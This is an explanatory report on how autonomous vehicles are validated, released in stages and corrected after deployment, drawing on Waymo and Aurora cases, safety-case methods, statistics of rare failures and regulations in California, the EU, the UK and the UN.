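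About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the injury rate in its human benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night, and it includes little or no driving in snow. Waymo also pools data from all its software releases, which is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect but doesn't show that the latest release is as safe as the average one.

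There is still little evidence on deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles would involve about three deaths, and even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of their 275-million-mile threshold. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report them separately. The right benchmark for cars on city streets may be quite different from a national rate that includes motorways and motorcycles. The national rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

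### How a low crash rate can hide a repeated failure

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its vehicles there an "imminent hazard". According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, three Waymo taxis entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and another reportedly failed to comply with a police vehicle slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo had already paused its freeway service in May over construction sites. Yet the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

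Both findings can be correct. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in any crash rate. Its comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways.

Even a failure that causes crashes can go unnoticed in the overall crash rate. Suppose a fleet meets a certain kind of work zone once every million miles, drives into it every time, and injures someone in one case out of 20. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would have 271 failures and about 14 injury crashes. Those crashes would add 0.05 per million miles to a rate like Waymo's 0.67, which has a statistical uncertainty of about 0.1 in either direction. The increase would be too small to detect in the overall rate, but an engineer who looked only at the work zones would see the problem immediately.

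Miles driven without a crash also prove little about rare conditions. If a condition makes up one mile in 10,000, a fleet that drives 275 million miles covers only 27,500 miles in that condition. If the fleet has no crashes, those miles show only that the crash rate in that condition is below about one per 9,000 miles. This upper limit is 10,000 times higher than the one for all 275 million miles.

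Tests aimed at particular conditions can help, but *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that they do not always find more faults than ordinary driving. As an example of when they help, suppose a developer can run 1,000 tests and has divided traffic into 100 kinds of scene. One kind, such as a closed work zone, makes up one in 10,000 encounters on the road, and the vehicle fails in half of them. A thousand random encounters would have only a 5% chance of revealing the fault, while ten tests of each kind of scene would almost certainly reveal it.

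Suppose instead that the fault lies in a kind of scene that makes up half of all encounters, and that the vehicle fails in 1% of those scenes. Ten tests of each kind of scene have only a 10% chance of finding this fault, while a thousand random encounters have a 99% chance. Fixing it would prevent 100 times as many failures as fixing the fault in the work zone. Ordinary driving can also reveal kinds of scene that nobody has listed, but if their frequencies have a heavy tail, many will not appear until long after the vehicle enters service.

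## Deciding on release and setting the stages of deployment

Altered recordings, simulations, track tests and road miles each give partial evidence of whether a vehicle is fit for the road. Before a release, someone has to combine this evidence and decide whether it is sufficient. If it is, they must also decide how many vehicles to deploy, where, and under what limits.

Many developers combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes how the company, which runs driverless trucks in Texas, builds one. Engineers start with a broad claim, such as that the trucks are acceptably safe on public roads, and divide it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Each use needs its own case. While a human operator sat in every truck, Aurora's case included claims about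 how it hired and trained operators. Those claims could not help show that a truck with no operator was safe, so Aurora prepared a separate case for its first driverless route.

### One claim worked down to its evidence

Take the claim "the vehicle detects crossing trucks in low sun in time to stop". Nobody can test it until the developer defines its terms. Suppose the vehicle drives at up to 20 metres per second (72 km/h), needs half a second to react, and can rely on braking at 4 metres per second squared on a damp road. To stop, it needs

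20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres.

"In time" could then mean that the system reports the truck while it is still at least 70 metres away. The extra ten metres allow for the system losing track of the truck for half a second. "Low sun" could mean that the sun is less than 15 degrees above the horizon and roughly ahead of the vehicle. A "crossing truck" could be any truck or trailer that stands or moves side-on across the lane.

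The claim depends on several smaller ones. The figures in this example are invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system reports the truck by 70 metres | 300 track approaches in low sun without a miss | The test trailers resemble those on the road | Up to 1% of approaches could still fail |
| It never loses the truck for more than half a second | The same approaches, scored over time | Glare on the track varies as much as on the road | Rare reflections may cause longer gaps |
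| The planner brakes for a truck on the object list | 10,000 simulated encounters | Simulated trucks move like real ones | A truck may stop halfway across or reverse |
| The brakes deliver 4 metres per second squared | Tests on a wet track | The tyres are in similar condition | Some vehicles may have worn tyres |
| The vehicle slows down if glare shortens its view | Tests with dazzled cameras | The lidar still works | Dirt may block the lidar at the same time |

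As with the stopped truck in fog, the first doubt matters more if the situation occurs often. If a vehicle meets a truck blocking its lane in low sun once every 200,000 miles, and the developer tolerates one such crash per 50 million miles, the system must fail in no more than 0.4% of encounters. Supporting that limit would take about 750 approaches without a failure, instead of 300. Alternatively, the developer could lower the vehicles' maximum speed, or keep them off roads with cross traffic when the sun is low.

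Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. A reviewer might discover that the 300 approaches used only three trailers, all with new reflective tape that returned strong lidar echoes, or that every approach took place in the evening because the track crew started work at nine. The tests would still be useful, but they would support a narrower claim than the one in the safety case.

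People who expect a system to be safe are bad at finding defeaters. In 2006, a fire on a British Nimrod patrol aircraft killed 14 people, although the aircraft had a safety case that should have identified the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), the team that writes Waymo's safety case is independent of the people who develop and run the tests. This should help, although both groups work for the company that wants to release the vehicle.

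### What the standards ask for

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case that addresses each item on its long lists of hazards and pitfalls, or explains why the item does not apply. It sets no minimum mileage or pass mark, but it requires an independent assessment and calls for developers to attach measurements, known as safety performance indicators, to their claims. For the claim about trucks, one indicator could be the distance at which the fleet first detects a side-on truck in low sun. If many of these distances fall below 70 metres, the claim is false, even if there has been no crash.

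ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and covers trained software such as the truck detector. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the network from those for the vehicle, specify what the training and test data must contain, and check that the data meet the specification. They must then analyse the network's errors and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A data specification that required side views of trailers would have exposed a gap like the one in the Tesla that crashed at Williston, whose camera chip had been trained to classify vehicles from their rear ends.

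ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design, verification and validation of the whole automated driving system at Levels 3 and 4. A developer who follows it has to show that the detector, planner, brakes and fallback work together, and has to keep monitoring safety after release. Both ISO documents belong to categories ISO uses for fields still in development, so they are not full international standards. Neither specifies how many misses are acceptable.

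### Waymo's release criteria

Favarò and colleagues at Waymo list twelve criteria that the company applies before it releases new software. Some compare the vehicle with a human benchmark. For example, Waymo simulates conflicts caused by other road users and compares the vehicle's results with those of a model driver who is unimpaired and looking at the hazard. It also uses real and simulated events to predict the release's crash rate at each level of severity. Other criteria cover traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and stops that block traffic.

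One criterion concerns how well Waymo's tests cover situations that could cause serious injuries and how quickly Waymo is still discovering new ones, which is the idea behind the Good-Turing estimate. Most of the other criteria concern whether people have finished work such as analysing hazards, verifying requirements and resolving bugs.

None of the twelve is a perception score. If the software missed a trailer seen from the side, the miss could count as a failed requirement, a bug or a predicted collision. The company therefore has to trace each miss to its possible consequences, even when the miss did no harm.

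At Waymo, the employee responsible for each criterion reports on the release, a committee of senior managers makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board weighs the criteria together, and no criterion formally takes priority, although single events have blocked releases. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a stricter order in which certain test failures end the assessment at once, and assessors weigh the remaining risks only if none of those failures occurs. Waymo's method lets the board consider context, but it also makes it easier to explain away a bad result. For something as basic as a trailer across the lane, a fixed failure rule seems safer.

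Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation but has not published them, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they are. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to determine readiness.

### What a stage can restrict

Waymo's board can approve software for release in stages. It also decides how gradually to introduce the software, how many miles the fleet may drive, and which new conditions to include, such as denser fog. It can allow fewer miles in some cities than in others. Even if the same rainfall limit applied everywhere, for instance, vehicles in a wet city would drive close to that limit more often.

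Speed limits make crashes both less likely and less severe. A car travelling at 20 metres per second has 78% more kinetic energy than the same car at 15. Limiting the fleet to 20 cars reduces the number of crashes that happen before someone notices a fault, but not the severity of each crash. A company can also carry freight or its own employees before it carries the public, though this doesn't protect people outside the vehicle.

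Human supervision can prevent harm, but it hides what the software would have done alone. Aurora estimates this by replaying its operators' interventions in simulation.

Restrictions also limit what the developer can learn, since a fleet that drives only in fair weather provides no evidence about how well its perception works in rain. It is best to relax one restriction at a time. If a fleet starts driving at night and in a new city in the same week, and its late detections double, engineers have to work out which change was responsible.

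### What a small fleet can reveal

Suppose a release contains an undiscovered fault that causes one severe failure per 500,000 miles, and each car drives 150 miles a day. The expected number of failures is

m = cars × days × 150 / 500,000,

and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − e^(−m).

| Stage | Miles | Expected failures | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cars for 60 days | 180,000 | 0.36 | 30% |
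| 200 cars for 60 days | 1.8 million | 3.6 | 97% |
| 3,000 cars for 14 days | 6.3 million | 12.6 | Over 99.99% |

The 20 cars will probably do no serious harm, but they have a 70% chance of finishing the stage without revealing the fault. They would have to drive for about 500 days to have a 95% chance of revealing it. If the developer treats 60 days without a failure as proof of safety and moves straight to 3,000 cars, the first severe failure will come after about a day on average, and about 13 will occur in the first two weeks.

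The average distance to the first failure is 500,000 miles whatever the size of the fleet. A small fleet limits the harm because fewer failures follow before the developer reacts. If the developer takes 14 days to diagnose the problem and withdraw the software, the expected number of further failures in that time is 0.08 for 20 cars, 0.8 for 200 and 12.6 for 3,000. If the developer can stop all 3,000 cars within a day, the expected number falls to 0.9, about the same as for 200 cars over 14 days.

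An intermediate stage also helps. If 20 cars drive for 60 days and then 200 cars do the same, the fault has about a 2% chance (e^(−3.96)) of going undetected in both stages. If it appears among the 200 cars and the developer takes 14 days to react, they can expect about two severe failures in total, compared with about 14 in a fleet of 3,000.

A developer can learn more from a small fleet by also counting warning signs, such as late detections. Suppose the fault causes 20 late detections for every severe failure. The 20 cars would then have about seven late detections in 60 days on average, and would almost certainly have at least one. However, the developer has to recognise these warning signs, and finding trucks that the system missed requires searching the raw sensor data.

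All these figures hold only if the fault can appear during the stage. If it occurs only in low winter sun, 20 cars driving in June will not encounter it.

### What a gate should contain

A gate between 20 cars and 200 could therefore set these conditions:

- The cars have driven at least 180,000 miles with the software that the larger fleet will use. They have met at least 300 side-on trucks, 50 of them in low sun.
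- They reported at least 98% of these trucks by 70 metres and all of them by 60 metres. Engineers have checked the raw recordings for trucks missing from the object list.
- If a car fails to report a truck in its path, the whole fleet stops driving in low sun within an hour. After a severe failure, the service stops completely.
- The head of safety, who does not report to the head of the taxi business, has to sign the decision and may refuse.

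The developer should write these conditions before the stage begins. Otherwise, the developer will be tempted to call a bad result an exception and start again. In the example above, a faulty release has a 70% chance of completing one 60-day stage without a severe failure. If the developer can repeat the stage once without fixing the fault, the chance of at least one clean stage rises to 91%.

The minimum of 50 encounters in low sun is meant to expose obvious problems. Even if the cars detect all 50 trucks in time, the true failure rate could be as high as 6%, so the gate still relies on the track tests in the safety case.

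The right to refuse a launch is harder to guarantee than a required number of test miles. Aurora's Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, can demand more work before it approves a launch. If the system fails a test of a safety requirement, the company may fix the problem or reduce the risk, or the board may accept the risk. Some risk always remains, so someone has to be able to accept it. But nobody outside Aurora can see how often the board does this or why.

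### How Aurora widened its service

Aurora began commercial driverless runs in April 2025 on a highway route between Dallas and Houston. At first, the trucks drove without a human operator only by day, in sustained winds of up to 25 mph and gusts of up to 35 mph. Before Aurora validated driverless operation in rain, the trucks monitored the weather and pulled off the road if it turned bad, according to Tomorrow's World Today.

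To support the launch, Aurora simulated fatal collisions that had occurred on the route between 2018 and 2022 and involved human-driven heavy trucks. In 29 cases, its system could have been driving the vehicle that started the collision, and Aurora reports that the system would have prevented all 29. This is a good test of whether the software avoids human mistakes, but not of whether it makes mistakes of its own.

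Aurora validated night driving in July 2025. By then, trucks with operators on board had driven more than 700,000 miles at night since the start of 2023, according to Aurora's *The road never sleeps* (2025). The next software release added a route from Fort Worth to El Paso.

The fourth release, in February 2026, allowed driverless operation in rain, fog and heavy wind. According to Aurora (2026), bad weather had constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025, which gave the company a strong commercial reason to widen the limits. It ran more than four million tests before clearing the release. The release also added a 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix. Changing the weather and the road together makes it harder to trace a new problem to either one, though Aurora can presumably sort its data by weather and route.

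Different stages can run at the same time. While Aurora drove without operators on its established routes, it began deliveries to customers' own sites with a safety operator in the cab, because it had not yet validated the routes to those sites, according to Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*. Aurora expanded its driverless operations to ten trucks in December 2025, then reduced the number in early 2026 to free trucks for validating new routes, according to its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026). Its driverless trucks carried an observer at a partner's request, but Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) announced a new truck model that would operate without one.

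By January 2026, Aurora had driven 250,000 driverless miles with no collision that it attributed to its own system. If all the miles were comparable, the rate of such collisions is below about one per 83,000 miles, with 95% confidence. Most of the miles were driven in fair weather, so they provide little evidence about fog.

In October 2026, Aurora reported more than 500,000 driverless miles and planned to grow from 30 trucks to 200 by the end of the year, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?*. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reports that the company expected to build 20 trucks a week from early December. If each of the 200 trucks drives 600 miles a day, the fleet will cover 500,000 miles about every four days. A fault that causes one severe failure per 500,000 miles on average would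 have had a 37% chance of not appearing in Aurora's first 500,000 miles, but would cause a failure about every four days in the larger fleet. Aurora could limit this risk by pausing at 60 or 100 trucks long enough to look for warning signs.

### California's permit sequence

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules requiring manufacturers to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they can apply for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists a minimum of 10,000 miles per phase for low-speed vehicles.

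A heavy truck therefore needs a million miles before deployment. At least 200,000 of them must be driven in California, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that up to 400,000 may come from elsewhere. The two reports agree if that allowance applies to each phase.

The fault in the earlier example would have an 18% chance of causing a failure in a light vehicle's 100,000 miles and an 86% chance in a truck's million miles. During the first half of those miles, a safety driver might prevent the failure, and the company would then have to recognise from its recordings what had nearly happened. The mileage requirement is a useful minimum, but it cannot replace the rest of the evidence.

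Manufacturers must also submit a safety case that covers at least 14 areas. The DMV evaluates its substance and may consult outside experts. Covington reports that the DMV rejected objections that this requirement goes beyond the definition of a safety case in UL 4600. Before it grants a deployment permit, the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", but the rules do not define that term. The department therefore has to decide case by case, and a manufacturer cannot know in advance exactly what will be enough.

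A company must submit more evidence and get a modified permit to make any of seven kinds of change, including a change to its days of operation. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions, and it used these powers in November 2026 to bar Waymo from freeways.

Companies that carry passengers need approval from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission. In November 2025, the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to most of Southern California, but the company still needed the commission's approval to start service in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

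Aurora and another developer, Kodiak, received California's first permits to test self-driving heavy trucks in August 2026. Although Aurora already ran trucks in Texas without an operator, it had to start in California with a safety driver. The trucks may not use roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless they are on a direct route. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Teamsters union asked a court on 5 August to repeal the rules. The union argues that the DMV did not properly study the economic impact or weigh the risk to other road users.

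### Who approves a release elsewhere

| Rules | Who approves the system before release | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | No federal agency | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets existing vehicle standards |
| EU | A member state's approval authority | Documents, audits and tests under Regulation 2022/1426 |
| UK | The transport secretary, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Whether the vehicle can drive safely and legally without human monitoring |
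| UN Regulation No. 185 | A national approval authority | The manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service |

At the federal level in the US, NHTSA encourages developers to publish safety self-assessments, but these are voluntary, and the agency neither approves nor comments on them. Once vehicles are on the road, it can investigate them and seek a recall. Federal rules can still delay a release over a detail, such as the requirement that truck drivers place warning triangles around a stopped truck, which a driverless truck cannot do. In October 2026, Land Line reported that the federal truck-safety agency had allowed warning beacons on the cab instead, despite opposition from independent truckers and safety groups.

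The EU regulation offers an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, in addition to the human-driving baseline, which *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) calls a minor weakness. At an average of 30 mph, that target is one death per 300 million miles, far more than any developer can drive before a first release. The authority therefore has to judge the developer's argument as well as its test results. The European Commission initially limited approvals to small series of up to 1,500 vehicles per type per year, which also restricted fleet size.

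In the UK, the safety principles under the 2024 Act must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter benchmark than the average driver. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, and to allow pilot passenger services by permit from spring 2026. A service that resembles a taxi also needs the local licensing authority's consent.

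The United Nations writes common vehicle rules but does not approve vehicles. Its vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that there are two versions. Under Regulation No. 185, one country's authority approves a system and other countries applying the regulation recognise the approval. A parallel technical regulation suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but each country must first write it into its own law. Countries have six months to object to Regulation No. 185 before it enters into force, so the first approvals under it cannot come before about the start of 2027.

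## Responding to failures found after deployment

Some faults appear only after the vehicles enter service. Suppose a driverless taxi drives between two cones into a closed freeway lane, continues for 300 metres and leaves without hitting anything. Workers may be in that lane the next night, so the company needs a procedure that begins when a vehicle wrongly enters a closed lane, even if it doesn't crash.

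### From the first event to a wider service

A sound response has seven steps, each of which should leave evidence that an outside reviewer could check.

| Step | What the company does | Evidence it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Finds the event in its own data, or hears of it from police, passengers or the public | Raw sensor data, software version, who noticed the event first |
| Restrict | Takes the fleet out of the conditions in which the failure could recur | Time of the order, the roads and vehicles it covers, any later breach |
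| Find the cause | Replays the recording through each stage of the software | Object list, planned path, a test of each suspected cause |
| Search | Looks for the same failure in other recordings | Number of encounters examined and number of failures |
| Correct | Changes the software, the maps, the operating limits or the instructions to remote assistants | The exact change and the failures it should prevent |
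| Retest | Tries cases the engineers have not seen, then repeats the old tests | Results on the unseen cases, and every case that only the new version fails |
| Widen | Lifts the restriction in stages, with a gate before each | Criteria written beforehand, results, name of the person who signed |

Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, so the company has to restrict operation before it knows the cause. The restriction should cover more than the conditions the engineers first suspect. If they suspect the software misses cones in the dark and ban only night driving, a taxi may still enter a closed lane during the day, because darkness may not be the cause. If a recent release introduced the fault, the company can also return to the previous one, though this brings back any faults the newer release had fixed.

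Engineers have to establish whether the software failed to recognise the closure or recognised it and the vehicle drove in anyway. More training images or a map of closures can help in the first case, but not if the software detected the cones and gave priority to getting around a slow truck.

The search should also count encounters that went well, because they are needed to calculate a failure rate. The company's data will lack some failures, and a second list from an independent observer helps estimate how many. Suppose a company knows of 30 cases in which its taxis passed a stopped school bus, a school district has 20 on camera, and 15 are on both lists. The company knows of 15 of the district's 20 cases, or 75%. If it also knows of 75% of all cases, the total is 30 / 0.75 = 40. The two lists contain 35 different cases, so about five are on neither. The actual number missing from both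 is probably higher, because both observers tend to notice the obvious cases.

### Freeway work zones

Waymo's taxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets, but freeways were a new domain when the company opened a driverless freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Construction and police activity both caused the service trouble within a year. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a Waymo engineering director had noted at the launch that both can be different on freeways.

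Outsiders learn about these failures mostly from recall filings. In the US, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns its taxis and updates their software itself, so a taxi may stay in service during the recall.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Six entries into planned work zones in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven taxis enter lanes under construction in the Bay Area |
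| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo installs new software and, from 25 June, returns to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the conditions for freeway driving |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California's DMV bars Waymo from the state's freeways |
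| 19 November | Waymo files a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

The taxis in Phoenix did not recognise the closures and drove past the signs on the ramps, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures. A month after the last Phoenix entries, the seven taxis in the Bay Area drove between cones. Waymo attributed these entries to the software failing to recognise the work zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The filing does not divide the seven entries between the two causes. Knowing about planned closures would do little to stop a taxi that had already detected the cones and still drove between them.

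The June software addressed both causes. It also made a taxi slow down on detecting that it might already be in a work zone, and Waymo gave its remote assistants more ability to intervene there. These are sensible additions because they limit the harm when a taxi gets in despite the other changes. But Waymo's first notice to NHTSA, on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms, and the amended one lists the changes without any test results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many work zones the software had handled correctly when the taxis began to return, nine days after the first of them received it. (Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July, perhaps because it was gradual.)

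Waymo extended its freeway service to Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A new series of entries into closed lanes began in October, and Rivers (2026) reports eight up to 6 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. That day, Waymo changed its operating limits so that its taxis would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three taxis drove into lanes closed off with cones, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*. The first restriction was evidently too narrow, and Waymo introduced it 36 days after the start of the period in which it counted the entries.

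The DMV's order cited two events, the entry of three taxis on Route 101 and the encounter with patrol cars on Interstate 280. They happened on 5 and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). The three taxis are probably among Waymo's eight. The DMV noted that these events followed an earlier restriction and corrective action. Waymo then also paused its driverless freeway service in every other market.

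The causes of the autumn entries are less clear than those of the spring ones. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the first eight taxis did not correctly identify lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. The published accounts do not establish whether the three taxis on 9 November failed to detect the cones or detected them and drove on. On Interstate 280, the software may well have detected the patrol cars as vehicles without recognising that they were holding back traffic, but Waymo would have to publish the object list to confirm this.

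Waymo says that none of the 11 autumn entries involved a collision or an injury, and it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The absence of collisions is good news, but it is weak evidence that such entries are safe. Even if 24% of them led to a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 11 entries. Three entries happened on each of two days within a week, which also makes "isolated" a doubtful description, unless the taxis were repeating one mistake at one closure.

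By 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping driverless taxis off freeways as an interim measure. It continues to test there with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV will review its order once Waymo provides evidence that the taxis can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. According to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman welcomed the order and pointed out that Waymo needs freeways for airport trips, a large part of the business it could win. The company therefore has a strong reason to return early, so someone independent of that business should approve the return.

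### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's taxis slowed or stopped for such buses, then drove on too soon. The main failure therefore came after the software had recognized the bus.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software had long included a function that keeps taxis from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend, and it could then classify a taxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and make the taxi drive on. Engineers call it a regression when a software change worsens something that used to work.

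Waymo broadly deployed the release in mid-September, and its own monitoring found the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. On 30 October, the company decided on a hotfix, an urgent change outside the normal release schedule, and finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in that time. Waymo's filing includes no restriction around schools during those weeks, although keeping the taxis away from bus routes at pick-up times would have been an obvious one.

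On 20 November, the Austin school district made a similar request, asking Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its vehicles would obey the law. By then Waymo considered the problem solved. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, claimed that the update had raised performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that, according to the district, Waymo refused and had received its 20th citation by 1 December, after the update.

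The hotfix appears to have dealt with only one of several causes. Waymo attributed 12 citations to the regression. Even if all 12 were from Austin, eight of the district's 20 would need another explanation. In Atlanta, the school district counted six cases starting in May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blames, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

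A case in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The taxi stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it had encountered a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Waymo's hotfix could not have prevented this, because the mistake was the assistant's. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Human drivers seem to be a low standard here, so Peña's claim could be true of a fleet that still passes stopped buses.

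On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the reported school bus safety violations happened after the company said the remedy was in place, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The remedy may still have reduced how often they happened. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair, and the following year had roughly 36 school weeks. If NHTSA's count started with that release and was split evenly before and after the repair, the weekly rate would have fallen by about three quarters.

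Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The months without a citation are some evidence that later changes helped, although they include the summer holidays. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation and an authority to act on it, so the absence of citations does not rule out further violations. Waymo could show much more clearly whether the changes helped by publishing how many stopped school buses its taxis met each month and how many they passed.

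### Flooded roads and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the taxi down and drove on. Recognition had worked at least in part, but it is unclear from the filing whether the software then underestimated the depth or whether Waymo had designed it to continue slowly through such water. Engineers would need better depth estimates in the first case and a stricter rule for stopping in the second.

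Waymo restricted operation the same day, much faster than it did for closed lanes in the autumn. It used weather limits and map changes to keep taxis away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding, and four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Yet CBS News reported that in May Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because taxis were entering flooded streets. The restriction may not have applied to those streets because they were slower, or the weather limits may not have covered those floods. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it required an amended report because Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy.

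Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, a taxi correctly stopped at an officer's signal, but crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the way ahead looked clear, the taxi drove on and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain the officer's instruction while the officer was out of view. A tester can look for this fault by having a van pass between the taxi and the officer. Uber's software in Tempe also discarded information it still needed, in that case because a label changed. Waymo completed its repair on 6 November, about six months after the collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

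### Why a repair can fail

Engineers often have very few examples of the failure they are trying to fix. Waymo had 13 freeway entries from the spring. If new software passed a replay of all 13, and they were independent examples of work zones, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in such zones would still be 21%. But the entries happened on only three days, and taxis that erred on the same day may have met the same closure. If there were only three independent examples, one for each day, the limit would rise to 63%.

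Even these limits are too favourable, because the engineers have already studied the examples. The test set should contain closures they have not seen, and the developer should split the recordings between training and test data by site. If five taxis recorded the same closed ramp, all five recordings should go in the same set, because a network trained on some of them could pass the test on the others by recognising the ramp.

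A test set built only from known incidents also leaves out variations on them. The spring filing describes ramp signs and cones, but in the autumn, patrol cars or construction vehicles blocked some of the lanes. Waymo may have tested such closures in June, but a team that relied on the spring recordings would have missed them. Testers can start from a known incident and replace the cones with barrels, knock some cones over, or put a parked patrol car in their place.

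Retraining a network can also cause regressions. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one fails 80. The new version may have repaired 50 of the old failures and introduced 30 new ones. The testers should examine those 30 individually before anyone approves the release, since one of them may involve a missed pedestrian whom the old version always detected.

The old tests reveal a regression only if they contain enough relevant scenes. Suppose a change makes the vehicle drive on too early at 2% of stopped school buses. A test set with 50 such buses has a 36% chance of showing no failure, and it would take about 150 to reduce that chance to 5%. Engineers who change a prediction method may not think of school buses, because they have not touched the code that stops the vehicle for them. They need a record of every function that uses the predictions, with tests for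 each.

A staged release offers another check. While half the fleet still runs the old version, the company can compare how often each half passes a school bus, enters a closed lane or brakes hard. Both halves drive in the same cities and weather, so a difference that chance cannot explain probably comes from the software. The comparison works best for failures common enough to occur within a few weeks.

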